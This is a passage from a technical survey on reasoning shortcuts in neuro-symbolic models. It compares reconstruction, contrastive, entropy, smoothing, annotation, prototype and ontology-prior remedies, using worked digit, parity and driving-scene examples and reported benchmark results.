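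The decoder for single concepts (last column) appears to work best for the unrestricted extractors. In task B, it must translate a predicted 0 or 1 into a true bit in the same way at every position. The extractor can therefore only copy all three bits or flip all three, and flipping all three changes the parity, so only copying remains. But the developer must know which part of the input belongs to which concept, and could use that knowledge to build an extractor that applies the same function to each part instead. That leaves only the intended mapping in both unrestricted cases, without any decoder. The decoder for single concepts adds most in tasks such as task A, where shortcuts survive even with a shared digit classifier.

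For their MNIST experiments, Marconato and colleagues used a whole-input decoder that turns 40 numbers into one image of both digits. The weaker exclusions in the fourth column therefore apply to their measured results, in which reconstruction alone did not produce the intended digits.

### Where the assumptions break down

The proof assumes that content and style are separate, but the loss does not enforce this. The extractor computes the style variables z from the same image as the concepts, so it can also encode the digit's identity in z. Suppose it maps both 2 and 5 to the concept 4 but encodes in z which digit was in the image. The decoder can then reconstruct either digit, so the collapse no longer increases the reconstruction loss. Even one continuous style variable can hold this information, since ten different values are enough to distinguish ten digits.

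Making z smaller can cause the opposite problem. If z is too small to encode the slant of the handwriting, the model can reduce its reconstruction loss by encoding the slant in the concepts. In task A, an extractor that reads both digits together could read an upright 3 + 2 as (3, 2) and a slanted one as (1, 4). Both predictions add up to 5, so the label loss is unaffected. The penalty would then favour a shortcut that varies with the handwriting, although the assumption rules out such shortcuts in theory.

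According to the 2026 overview, the decoder also makes the model larger, harder to train and more computationally demanding. It can conflict with other remedies too. A penalty that keeps concept predictions uncertain makes them less informative, but reconstruction requires them to carry as much information as possible, so no model can fully satisfy both.

Marconato and colleagues add in the overview that the concepts must correspond to distinct, separable visual features. Handwritten digits on a plain background meet this condition, but the street scenes in BDD-OIA do not. To rebuild a pedestrian, the model first has to isolate the person from the background, which, according to the overview, it cannot do from raw pixels alone. It would need bounding boxes (rectangles drawn around objects) or segmentation masks (which mark each object's pixels). Someone has to supply these or run another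 network to predict them, so the penalty is much less appealing as a remedy that needs no annotation.

Street scenes also make leakage more likely. The 21 concepts of BDD-OIA describe lights, lanes, obstacles and the state of the road, but not the buildings, the weather or the colour of the cars. The style variables would have to describe all of that, and if they could, they could easily describe a pedestrian as well. In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues tried an entropy penalty and concept annotations on BDD-OIA, but not reconstruction.

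### Contrastive learning as a cheaper alternative

Contrastive learning also discourages collapse, but it compares predictions with one another instead of reconstructing the input. The training program makes an altered copy of each image, for example by shifting or slightly rotating a digit. The loss favours similar concept predictions for an image and its copy (a positive pair) and different predictions for an image and any other image in the same training batch (a negative pair).

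The 2026 overview mentions infoNCE as a readily available loss of this kind. In its usual form, the loss for image i is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(u_i, u_i^{+})/\tau\big)}{\exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(u_i, u_i^{+})/\tau\big) + \sum_{j}\exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(u_i, u_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Here u_i is the prediction for the image, u_i⁺ the prediction for its altered copy, and the u_j the predictions for the negatives. The function sim measures how similar two predictions are, and the positive number τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. If the extractor gives every image the same prediction, all the terms are equal, and with 99 negatives the loss is log 100, about 4.6. The loss approaches 0 when u_i is much more similar to u_i⁺ than to any u_j.

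An extractor that reads both 3 and 5 as 4 gives identical predictions to many negative pairs, which raises the contrastive loss. Marconato and colleagues therefore consider the practical effect of contrastive learning similar to that of reconstruction. They also judge it easier to implement and much easier to optimise, because it needs no decoder. In task A, the loss has to be computed on single digits, because the predictions for the two whole inputs already differ. A decoder for the whole input has the same limitation.

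Contrastive learning does not rule out one-to-one relabelling either. If an extractor calls every 3 a 1 and every 1 a 3, the swap does not change which predictions are equal, and a standard similarity measure gives the same loss.

Marconato and colleagues also point out that contrastive learning has no formal guarantee of reducing the number of shortcuts. One obstacle is that a batch of more than ten digit images must contain two images of the same digit, and the loss treats them as a negative pair although their concepts are the same. The loss may therefore be lower for an extractor that maps thick 4s and thin 4s to different digits. The intended mapping need not minimise such a loss, so the argument that a penalty removes only shortcuts does not apply. How far the loss distorts the concepts then depends on its weight λ relative to the label loss.

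The alterations must also preserve the concepts. Marconato and colleagues warn that rotation can turn one digit into another. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so using the two as a positive pair would teach the extractor to map 6 and 9 to the same concept. In a driving scene, mirroring the image swaps the left and right lanes, and changing its colours can turn a red light green.

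## What do entropy and smoothing penalties change?

An extractor that predicts a red light in every stop scene, whether or not there is one, uses few of the available concept combinations. It also assigns each prediction a probability close to 1. Entropy penalties encourage the extractor to use more combinations, and smoothing discourages such extreme probabilities. Both are computed from the probabilities that the extractor already outputs, so they need no decoder, altered images or annotated concepts.

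### Three entropies

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a distribution p spreads its probability over m values:

$$\mathsf{H}(p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j \log p_j$$

The entropy is 0 when one value has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, log m, when all m values are equally likely. Dividing by log m gives the normalised entropy, which lies between 0 and 1.

Researchers studying reasoning shortcuts apply this measure to three distributions. Per-concept entropy uses p(C_i), the extractor's average prediction for one concept over a batch of training images. Joint entropy uses p(C), the same average for complete combinations of concepts. Single-input entropy uses p(C | x), the prediction for a single image. The table gives the normalised values for four extractors in the driving task, where the two concepts are red light and pedestrian (arithmetic).

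| Extractor's behaviour | Per-concept | Joint | Single-input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of "neither" on every image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certain of "neither" on half the images and of "both" on the rest | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Certain of each of the four combinations on a quarter of the images | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives each concept a probability of 0.5 on every image | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the joint entropy is at its maximum, so is every per-concept entropy, but the second row shows that the converse fails. The last two rows have the same entropies over the batch, although one extractor is always certain and the other never is. A standard identity explains why:

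$$\mathsf{H}[p(C)] = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathsf{H}[p(C \mid x)] + I(X; C)$$

The mutual information I(X; C) measures how much the prediction depends on the image. A model can therefore raise the joint entropy by predicting different concepts for different images, or by being less certain about the concepts in each image.

### A collapse with perfect scores

Marconato and colleagues tested the per-concept version in 2023. For k concepts, where concept i has m_i possible values, their penalty is

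$$P_{\mathsf{H}} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathsf{H}_{m_i}\big[p_\theta(C_i)\big]$$

where H with the subscript m_i is the normalised entropy. They credit a 2021 article by Manhaeve and colleagues on DeepProbLog with showing that this loss improves concept quality. In the 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues cite the same article for a joint version, which rewards the model for spreading its predictions evenly over all combinations of concepts.

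The two versions exclude different mappings in task B, the parity task. Suppose all eight bit patterns are equally common, and the extractor maps every even pattern to 000 and every odd one to 111. The labels are all correct, since 000 is even and 111 is odd. Each predicted bit is 1 for half of the inputs, so all three distributions are uniform and the per-concept penalty is 0, even though the extractor has reduced eight patterns to two.

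Many other collapses have a per-concept penalty of 0. The penalty is 0 when each predicted bit is 1 for exactly four of the eight patterns. Mappings that fit the labels meet this condition when the extractor makes each even prediction as often as the one with every bit flipped, such as 011 as often as 100. Of the 65,536 mappings that fit the labels, 2,716 meet the condition, and 2,140 of those send different patterns to the same prediction (arithmetic).

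The joint version excludes all 2,140. A mapping that sends everything to 000 or 111 has a joint entropy of 1 bit out of a possible 3, so its penalty is two thirds. A deterministic mapping has a penalty of 0 only if it uses each of the eight predictions once, which leaves the 576 one-to-one mappings that also survive a reconstruction penalty. If the extractor has a separate function for each bit, neither version excludes anything, because the three remaining shortcuts only flip bits and are therefore one-to-one.

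Joint entropy is weaker than reconstruction against non-deterministic shortcuts. Suppose the extractor maps every even pattern to a uniform distribution over the four even patterns, and every odd pattern to a uniform distribution over the four odd ones. It predicts every label correctly and has the maximum joint entropy, but its concepts reveal only the input's parity. A reconstruction penalty would exclude this solution.

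The joint version is also harder to apply when there are many concepts. The 21 binary concepts of BDD-OIA have about 2.1 million combinations. If the extractor predicts one combination with certainty for each image, a batch of 512 images can cover at most 512 combinations, which limits the joint entropy to 9 of a possible 21 bits. The penalty then cannot fall below 1 − 9/21 ≈ 0.57 unless the extractor becomes less certain about individual images. The per-concept version avoids this problem because it needs only 21 separate averages.

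### When the true concepts are unevenly distributed

In task B the intended mapping has a penalty of 0, so the penalty can remove only shortcuts. The intended mapping's penalty is 0 because the training data contain an even mix of bit patterns. Real roads don't have an even mix, since red lights are more common than pedestrians in front of the car. Suppose that half of the training scenes are empty, 45% contain only a red light, 5% contain only a pedestrian, and none contain both. The correct extractor reports a red light in 45% of scenes and a pedestrian in 5%. The normalised entropies are 0.993 and 0.286, so the correct extractor's penalty is 1 − (0.993 + 0.286)/2 = 0.36.

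An extractor that reports both a red light and a pedestrian in every stop scene has a penalty of 0, because it reports each concept in exactly half of the scenes, and its label loss is also 0. Its total loss is lower than the intended mapping's for every positive λ, so no weight makes the intended mapping optimal. An ambulance that reused these concepts would stop at every red light, even in an emergency.

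The next table compares extractors that label every scene correctly and predict "neither" on an empty road. The joint penalty is 1 minus the normalised joint entropy (arithmetic).

| Prediction for red light only (45%) | Prediction for pedestrian only (5%) | Per-concept penalty | Joint penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| red light | pedestrian (intended) | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| pedestrian | red light | 0.36 | 0.38 |
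| red light | red light | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| both | both | 0 | 0.50 |
| both | red light | 0.004 | 0.38 |
| red light, and a pedestrian with probability 0.5 | the same | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The per-concept penalty is higher for the shortcut that calls every pedestrian a red light (0.50) than for the intended mapping (0.36). But nine deterministic mappings fit the labels of these three scenes, and five of the eight shortcuts among them have a lower penalty than the intended mapping.

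The joint penalty never favours a deterministic shortcut over the intended mapping, because a function of the true concepts cannot have more entropy than the concepts themselves. It has equal entropy only if it keeps all the occurring combinations apart. A non-deterministic shortcut can still have a lower joint penalty than the intended mapping, as the last row of the table shows (0.25 instead of 0.38). This extractor guesses whether there is a pedestrian in each stop scene, which gives its predicted concepts more entropy than the true ones.

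In task A the intended mapping cannot bring the penalty to 0 either, because it uses only four of the ten digits. The penalty can still rank the 60 mappings that fit the labels. If the two sums are equally common and the program computes the entropy separately for the left and right digits, 48 mappings share the lowest penalty. If it pools the two positions, only the 36 mappings that give all four digits different readings have the lowest penalty (arithmetic).

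The six unused digits also disturb the label predictions. If the extractor moves a small probability ε from a correct digit to an unused one, the label loss grows roughly in proportion to ε, while the entropy grows roughly in proportion to ε log(1/ε). Whatever the value of λ, the entropy gain outweighs the added label loss when ε is small enough. The optimum of the whole objective therefore always leaves some probability on wrong labels, though very little when λ is small.

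In the overview, Marconato and colleagues say that entropy maximisation is easy to implement and requires little computation, and they recommend it when a model collapses its concepts into a few combinations. They add that no formal result shows it reduces the number of shortcuts. The driving example suggests that any such result would need an assumption about how often each concept occurs.

### Smoothing single predictions

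Smoothing acts on the prediction for one image. Its aim is to bring the probabilities of the most and least likely concept combinations closer together, so that the extractor never puts all its probability on one combination. One way to do this is to divide the network's raw scores a_j by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(a_j/T)}{\sum_l \exp(a_l/T)}$$

If the scores of two values differ by 4, the higher-scoring value has a probability of 0.98 at temperature T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 4. But a network can undo the temperature by learning scores T times as large, so limiting the probabilities also requires limiting the scores. The other way to smooth the probabilities is to penalise high activations during training.

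In 2023, Marconato and colleagues grouped smoothing with the entropy penalty as heuristics against the overconfidence typical of deterministic shortcuts, and used the entropy penalty to represent the group in their experiments. It represents smoothing poorly because it measures the batch as a whole. An extractor can be certain about every image and still have a penalty of 0, as the third row of the first table shows. Experiments with the batch penalty therefore provide little evidence about smoothing.

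The theoretical case for smoothing comes from Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*. They define the shortcut risk R_s as the loss on the true concepts minus the loss on the labels, so it is large when a model predicts labels well and concepts badly. Without restrictions on the extractor this risk can be infinite. They then assume that, for every input, the most likely concept combination is at most η times as probable as the least likely one. Under this assumption the expected risk satisfies

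$$\mathbb{E}[R_s] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(C - D_{KB}) + \ln\eta + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln C$$

In this formula, C is the number of concept combinations, and D_KB is the average number of combinations that the rules exclude once the label is known. C − D_KB is therefore the average number of combinations that could explain a label. In task B, C is 8 and four combinations could explain each label, so with η = 10 the bound is 0.69 + 2.30 + 1.04 = 4.03. Yang and colleagues' version for a finite training set adds terms that depend on the sample size, but the terms ln η and ½ ln C remain however many examples there are.

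The bound limits how bad the concepts can be relative to the labels, but it does not favour the right concepts. It is lowest at η = 1, where the extractor gives all eight patterns the same probability regardless of the input. Suppose η = 10 and the extractor can represent any distribution that satisfies the limit. If it makes the true pattern ten times as likely as each of the others, that pattern has a probability of 10/17 and the correct label has a probability of 13/17, or 0.76. If it makes all four patterns with the right parity ten times as likely as the rest, the correct label has a probability of 40/44, or 0.91. The label loss is therefore lower for the second extractor, even though it gives the true pattern a probability of only 0.23. Neither extractor can give the correct label a probability of 1.

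A weaker form of smoothing limits only the highest probability. In the overview, Marconato and colleagues show that an equal mixture of two combinations with the same label avoids this penalty. In the driving task, for example, the extractor could predict an equal mixture of "red light only" and "both" in every stop scene. No combination would then have a probability above 0.5, but "pedestrian only" would have a probability of 0, so the concept loss would be infinite in scenes with only a pedestrian.

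This mixture violates the condition that Yang and colleagues impose, so it does not contradict their theorem. Two of the four combinations have a probability of 0, so no finite η can bound the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities. Relying on the theorem requires enforcing a minimum probability above 0 for every combination, including those that the rules exclude for the given label. That minimum also keeps the label probability below 1.

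### Two related losses with other aims

Two methods from the wider literature on learning with rules resemble these penalties but were designed for other problems. Li, Liu and colleagues wanted to stop networks from satisfying rules trivially, for example by never predicting P when the rule is "if P then Q" (*Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, 2024; earlier conference version, 2023). *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* describes trivial satisfaction as a particular problem when only some of the data have labels and the rules provide most of the supervision.

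Li and colleagues rewrite the rule as "not P, or Q" and give each alternative a cost S, which is 0 when that alternative holds. The cost of the whole rule is

$$\min_{0 \le \tau \le 1}\; \tau\, S(\text{not } P) + (1-\tau)\, S(Q)$$

Training fits the weight τ together with the network, and τ indicates which alternative satisfies the rule for each input. If several conditions must all hold, a maximum over similar weights emphasises the condition with the highest loss, which makes the objective a minimax problem. Li and colleagues also reformulated the training loss to avoid setting the rules' weight by hand.

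They tested the method on handwritten digits, replacing the labels of all the 6s with a rule: if an image turned upside down is a 9, then the image itself is a 6. A network trained with the semantic loss satisfied the rule for 97.0% of the 6s in the test data, but it did so by not classifying the rotated image as a 9, and never by predicting a 6. With the new method, the network predicted a 6 for 97.7% of them, and its accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the rule.

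The labelled 9s probably explain much of this success, because they fixed the meaning of the condition in the rule. A neuro-symbolic predictor trained on labels alone has no such examples for any concept. In the driving task, the rule for a stop scene is "red light or pedestrian", and the cost of an "or" is the lower of the costs of its two sides. An extractor that is certain of a red light therefore has a cost of 0, even if the scene contains only a pedestrian. The cost function allows probability to be spread in the way Marconato and colleagues object to, but doesn't require it, since a confident shortcut also has the minimum cost.

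*Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization* (Ahmed, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lowers the entropy instead of raising it. The paper deals with structured prediction, in which a network outputs many connected values at once, such as the edges of a path through a graph. Labelled examples are scarce in such tasks. An older method, entropy regularisation, uses unlabelled data by rewarding confident predictions. It assumes that examples of one class form a cluster and that the boundaries between classes should not cut through clusters. However, the method can make a network confident in an output that breaks the rules, such as a set of edges that do not form a path.

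Ahmed and colleagues therefore compute the entropy over valid outputs only. If V is the set of outputs that satisfy the rules, their loss for one input x is

$$\mathsf{H}(Y \mid V, x) = -\sum_{y \in V} p(y \mid V, x)\,\log p(y \mid V, x)$$

where p(y | V, x) is the probability of the output y after the invalid outputs have been removed and the rest rescaled to add up to 1. The loss is 0 when all the remaining probability lies on one valid output. In their experiments they combine it with the semantic loss, which moves probability from invalid outputs to valid ones. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024) repeats the motivation: enforcing the rules alone does little to make the network learn features that help it classify.

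The sum over valid outputs is hard to compute in general. If all valid outputs are equally likely, the entropy is the logarithm of their number, so computing it requires counting the solutions of a logical formula. Ahmed and colleagues compile the rules into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates and use it to compute the entropy in time proportional to the circuit's size. In the worst case, the circuit is exponentially larger than the rules.

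If the loss were applied to concepts, the valid outputs for a training image would be the concept combinations that lead to its label. In a stop scene, an extractor that spreads its probability evenly over the three valid combinations has a loss of ln 3, about 1.10, while one that is certain of any of the three has a loss of 0. In task B, all 65,536 deterministic mappings that fit the labels have a loss of 0, so the loss excludes none of the deterministic shortcuts. It excludes the half-and-half mixture that escapes a limit on the highest probability only if the extractor splits the probability within a single image. An extractor that is certain of "red light only" in some pedestrian scenes and of "both" in others still has a loss of 0.

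## How far do losses on labelled concepts narrow the choice?

The reconstruction, contrastive and entropy penalties do not rule out one-to-one relabellings, such as swapping pedestrians and red lights, because none of these penalties depends on the concepts' names. A loss on labelled concepts can rule them out because it compares predicted concepts with annotated ones. The number it rules out depends mainly on the amount of annotation and the extractor's architecture.

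### Cross-entropy on annotated concepts

Marconato and colleagues add a cross-entropy loss on the concepts to the label loss. For an image x whose annotations give the true values g_i of the concepts in a set I, the penalty is

$$P_C(x) = -\sum_{i \in I} \log p_\theta(C_i = g_i \mid x)$$

If the annotator marked a pedestrian in a scene and the extractor gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.2, the penalty is −log 0.2, about 1.61. The penalty is 0 only if the extractor gives every annotated value a probability of 1.

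Let S be the set of ground-truth combinations with annotations, and α_i(g) the value that a mapping predicts for concept i. By Proposition 5 of the 2023 paper, the number of deterministic mappings that minimise the penalty is

$$\sum_{\alpha \in A} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ \bigwedge_{g \in S} \bigwedge_{i \in I} \alpha_i(g) = g_i \Big\}$$

A surviving mapping must agree with every annotation. The proposition assumes that the concepts can be recovered from the image, but it also holds when the rules allow several labels. If the annotations are correct, the intended mapping has a penalty of 0, so the penalty removes only shortcuts.

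Labelling only some of the concepts can be enough for a particular task. In the driving task, 27 mappings fit the rule "pedestrian or red light". If annotators label pedestrians in all four kinds of scene but not the lights, four mappings remain by direct count. One is correct, and the other three are shortcuts that get the light wrong only when there is a pedestrian. The ambulance's decision on an emergency call depends only on pedestrians, so it would be right under any of the four.

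Excluding every shortcut takes many annotations when the extractor is unrestricted. In task B, each unannotated bit pattern still has four possible predictions, so annotating m of the eight patterns leaves 4^(8−m) mappings, or four when seven are annotated. The table shows the counts when half of the annotated patterns are even and half are odd, with and without a perfect reconstruction penalty (arithmetic).

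| Annotated patterns | Labels and annotations | With reconstruction as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 | 576 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 36 |
| 4 | 256 | 4 |
| 6 | 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

Reconstruction reduces the number of patterns that need annotation by two, because once three of the four even patterns have the right names, only one name is left for the fourth, and the same holds for the odd patterns. Annotating two of the three bits in all eight patterns also leaves only the identity, since the parity then fixes the third bit. Annotating only one bit in every pattern leaves 2⁸ = 256 mappings without reconstruction.

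A restricted extractor needs far fewer annotations. If each bit in task B has its own function, annotating two bits of a single pattern excludes all three shortcuts. Task A has 60 admissible mappings under a shared digit classifier. Annotating the digit 4 also fixes the reading of 5 and leaves six mappings, and annotating 2 as well leaves only the correct one. In MNIST-EvenOdd, annotating 4 fixes all the even digits and reduces the 36 mappings to six, and also annotating 9 leaves one. Marconato and colleagues annotated these two digits in their experiments, but the annotations alone did not produce the intended concepts.

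These counts are of concept combinations, but annotators label individual images. The proof of Proposition 5 averages the loss over all images of each annotated combination. A single annotated image of a 4 constrains the output only for that image, so a flexible network could read it correctly and still read every other 4 as a 3. Annotators therefore have to label enough different handwriting for the network to generalise. BDD-OIA has about 16,000 training frames and 21 concepts, so full annotation takes about 336,000 yes-or-no judgements (16,000 × 21).

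### One labelled image per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, try to make a few annotated images sufficient. They use prototypical networks, a method for classifying images from few examples. The network maps each image x to a vector z, called its embedding. The average embedding of the annotated images of a concept value c is the prototype μ_c of that value, and the extractor turns distances from the prototypes into probabilities:

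$$p_\theta(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z - \mu_c \rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\lVert z - \mu_{c'} \rVert^2)}$$

If an image's squared distance is 1 from the prototype for the digit 3, 3 from the prototype for the digit 8, and much larger from all the others, its probability of being a 3 is 0.88. When a value has several annotated images, training uses some of them to compute the prototype and penalises the network for misclassifying the rest. Images without annotations contribute the usual loss from DeepProbLog, the semantic loss or Logic Tensor Networks.

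The prototypes matter because the label loss strengthens whichever valid reading is already most probable. Suppose that in the example 3 + 2 = 5, the extractor gives the left image probabilities of 0.5 for 3, 0.3 for 1 and 0.2 for 7, and the right image 0.5 for 2, 0.3 for 4 and 0.2 for 9. Only the pairs (3, 2) and (1, 4) add up to 5, with probabilities 0.25 and 0.09. Given the label, the left image is therefore a 3 with probability 0.74, and a gradient step raises the score for 3 and lowers the score for 1. In an ordinary network, the random initial weights may make the wrong pair more probable. Prototypes favour the right pair if the images resemble the annotated 3 and 2.

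Expanding the squared distance in Andolfi and Giunchiglia's classifier shows that it is an ordinary softmax layer with weights 2μ_c and biases −‖μ_c‖². The gradient of the label loss with respect to z therefore has the same form as in a standard network. Andolfi and Giunchiglia derive this gradient and argue that, unlike in a standard network, it takes account of an image's similarity to each prototype, but the difference is that the weights are tied to the embeddings of annotated images.

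Andolfi and Giunchiglia's count of shortcuts assumes separability, meaning that all images with the same true value share a nearest prototype and images with different values have different ones. The nearest prototype may still have the wrong name. But if the prototype for 4 is the embedding of one annotated 4, that image is at distance zero from it, so by separability every other 4 must also be nearest to it. Under this assumption, a mapping survives only if it fits the labels and predicts every annotated value correctly. (The printed formula also requires the true value to equal every annotated value at once, which is impossible for two or more and presumably a slip.) They conclude that annotating one image per value leaves as few shortcuts as annotating every image of that value.

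Separability also rules out collapse, even without annotations. In task A, it reduces the 60 mappings to the 36 that give all four digits different readings, and annotating one 4 then leaves two mappings (arithmetic). Much of the guarantee therefore comes from assuming separability, which training doesn't ensure.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested the method on three rsbench tasks. In Kand-Logic, the images show geometric figures with three possible shapes and three possible colours, and the label depends on whether the figures form a given pattern. For this task and MNIST-EvenOdd, they annotated one image per concept value. For BDD-OIA, they annotated 126 frames with all 21 concepts. The pretrained networks learned from the annotated images before the main training, with over 150 altered copies added for Kand-Logic and MNIST-EvenOdd. The table gives the F1 score on the concepts, which combines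 precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Task | System | No annotations | Pretrained | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | semantic loss | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Kand-Logic | DeepProbLog | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Kand-Logic | semantic loss | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
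| Kand-Logic | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

On MNIST-EvenOdd, the prototypes clearly help beyond the annotations alone. On Kand-Logic, pretraining does nearly as well, which Andolfi and Giunchiglia attribute to how uniform the figures look. The gain on BDD-OIA is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.13 without annotations and 0.15 with prototypes. The prototypes did reduce the collapse score there from 0.82 to 0.35, where 0 means no collapse, but the concept F1 of 0.16 is still very poor. Separability is much less plausible for pedestrians in street scenes than for printed triangles, because pedestrians vary far more.

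Prototypes also made training less sensitive to the number of unannotated images. As Andolfi and Giunchiglia added more unannotated BDD-OIA frames, a standard extractor given the same annotations learned worse concepts, while the prototype model stayed stable.

The method needs at least two annotated values for each group of mutually exclusive values, such as the three colours. It places the prototypes of values without annotations at random around the average of the known ones. This gives those prototypes no information about their concepts, so the rules alone have to determine what they mean. On Kand-Logic, the concept F1 of DeepProbLog with prototypes fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one value had no annotated image, and to 0.42 when two had none.

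### Searching for solutions with prototypes

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* introduces Soft-PNet, which keeps the prototypes but replaces the loss that enforces the rules. Before training, a solver or generator produces a collection of concept combinations that satisfy the rules. For each training example, the program selects K combinations that lead to the correct label and assigns a weight to each:

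$$w_j = \frac{p_\theta(c^{(j)} \mid x)^{1/\gamma}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} p_\theta(c^{(l)} \mid x)^{1/\gamma}}$$

The probability p_θ is computed from the distances to the prototypes, and a lower temperature γ gives more weight to the most probable combination. In the example above, (3, 2) and (1, 4) have weights of 0.74 and 0.26 at γ = 1, and 0.89 and 0.11 at γ = 0.5 (calculated here). These weights give separate target probabilities for each image. At γ = 1, the targets for the left image are 0.74 for "3" and 0.26 for "1". The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's predictions are from these targets. Training adds the usual prototype loss on the annotated images and their altered copies.

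The selection changes during training. In a procedure called a Metropolis walk, the program proposes another valid combination, such as another digit pair with the same sum, and is more likely to accept it if the prototypes give it a higher probability.

If γ = 1 and the selection contains every combination that fits the label, this loss has the same gradient as the ordinary label likelihood (arithmetic). The search therefore adds no information about what the concepts mean; that information has to come from the annotated images. The accuracies in the table are consistent with this. They are given in per cent over ten random initialisations, with one annotated image per concept value for the two prototype methods. Soft grounding, an earlier method, performs a similar search guided only by the network's own predictions. In Visual Sudoku, the task is to decide whether a 4 × 4 board of handwritten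 digits is valid.

| Task | Method | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | soft grounding | 27.3 ± 11.5 | 5.1 ± 4.7 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | prototypes and semantic loss | 85.4 ± 17.2 | 73.8 ± 29.8 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Soft-PNet | 96.4 ± 6.3 | 93.0 ± 12.2 |
| Visual Sudoku | soft grounding | 31.8 ± 16.0 | 75.8 ± 9.7 |
| Visual Sudoku | prototypes and semantic loss | 98.8 ± 0.3 | 91.2 ± 2.3 |
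| Visual Sudoku | Soft-PNet | 98.6 ± 0.6 | 89.8 ± 4.0 |
| Kand-Logic | prototypes and semantic loss | 91.5 ± 2.3 | 83.8 ± 3.7 |
| Kand-Logic | Soft-PNet | 90.3 ± 2.2 | 81.6 ± 7.4 |

Andolfi and Giunchiglia reported a concept accuracy of 0.98 on MNIST-EvenOdd for prototypes with the semantic loss, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The later paper reports 0.85 for the same combination, with a standard deviation of 0.17, and attributes the spread to runs that ended in shortcuts. Differences in set-up may explain part of the gap, but one annotated image per digit evidently doesn't prevent shortcuts reliably.

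The paper also tested Soft-PNet on Visual Sudoku with parts removed one at a time. Without the prototypes as a guide, digit accuracy fell from 98.6% to 90.0%, and the F1 score for board validity fell from 88.5% to 32.0%. The second drop is much larger partly because a board has 16 cells. If errors are independent, a digit accuracy of 90% gives a fully correct board only about 19% of the time (0.9^16). The paper calls the loss of the prototypes the most damaging change, but its reported scores are lower when the program keeps only one candidate combination, with a digit accuracy of 73.0% and a board F1 of 2.7%.

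Training Soft-PNet on Visual Sudoku also took about half as long per epoch as training prototypes with the semantic loss. The formula for Soft-PNet's loss is the same for every task, but the developer still has to design the collection of solutions and the rule for proposing new ones. If the collection doesn't represent the possible solutions well, the model learns the concepts less well.

### Background rules as a soft prior

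Additional knowledge about the concepts can sometimes take the place of annotated examples. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, use an ontology, a set of axioms about how the concepts relate, such as "a traffic light is not red and green at once". Some axioms are hard and exclude every combination that violates them. The others are soft and only lower its score:

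$$s(c) = \mathbb{1}\{c \text{ satisfies the hard axioms}\}\;\exp\Big(-\beta \sum_j \lambda_j v_j(c)\Big)$$

Here v_j(c) is 0 if the combination c satisfies soft axiom j and at most 1 otherwise, λ_j is the weight of the axiom, and β sets the strength of the whole prior. With βλ_j = 2, fully violating axiom j multiplies the score by e⁻², about 0.14. For each training example, the objective to maximise is

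$$\log Z_y(x) - \log Z_{\text{all}}(x)$$

where Z_all is the sum of p_θ(c | x) s(c) over all combinations, and Z_y is the same sum over those that lead to the correct label y.

Song and Hoehndorf point out that the soft prior cancels when the extractor is certain of one combination with the right label, because both sums then contain only that term. It also cancels for any extractor that puts all its probability on combinations that have the right label and satisfy the hard axioms (arithmetic). Every shortcut that fits the labels and the hard axioms therefore remains optimal for any β. The soft axioms can influence which solution training reaches only while some probability still lies on wrong labels. Omitting Z_all would make the prior matter at the optimum too, but doing so reduced concept F1 from 0.362 to 0.113 on a six-concept version of BDD-OIA.

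The prior can also help choose the concepts after training. Structured decoding uses the extractor's probabilities and the axioms to select the highest-scoring combination of concepts for the model's predicted label. If the extractor splits its probability equally between two combinations with that label, and one violates an axiom with βλ_j = 2, the other's share of the weight works out to 88%.

Song and Hoehndorf measured both effects on MNIST-Add, their version of MNIST-Addition, in which the two digits in the training data follow an order that their sum does not reveal. The strongest prior included this order as an axiom. With structured decoding, their method reached a concept F1 above 0.85, which they call near-oracle, in nine of ten random initialisations, while DeepProbLog and three other baselines never did. The method's average F1 was 0.915 with structured decoding but 0.498 for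 the network's own predictions, compared with 0.991 for a network trained with full concept annotation. The lower figure is relevant to reusing the extractor in a task with different labels, where this decoding is not available.

The gain came almost entirely from the order axiom. Without it, the F1 of the network's own predictions fell to 0.260, close to the 0.222 with no soft or hard axioms beyond the basic encoding of the task. An axiom can distinguish two concepts only if swapping them changes its meaning, and "not both red and green" means the same after the swap. A baseline that imposed the same axioms as hard constraints had no near-oracle runs, which is hard to explain because a hard order rule should also exclude swapped digits.

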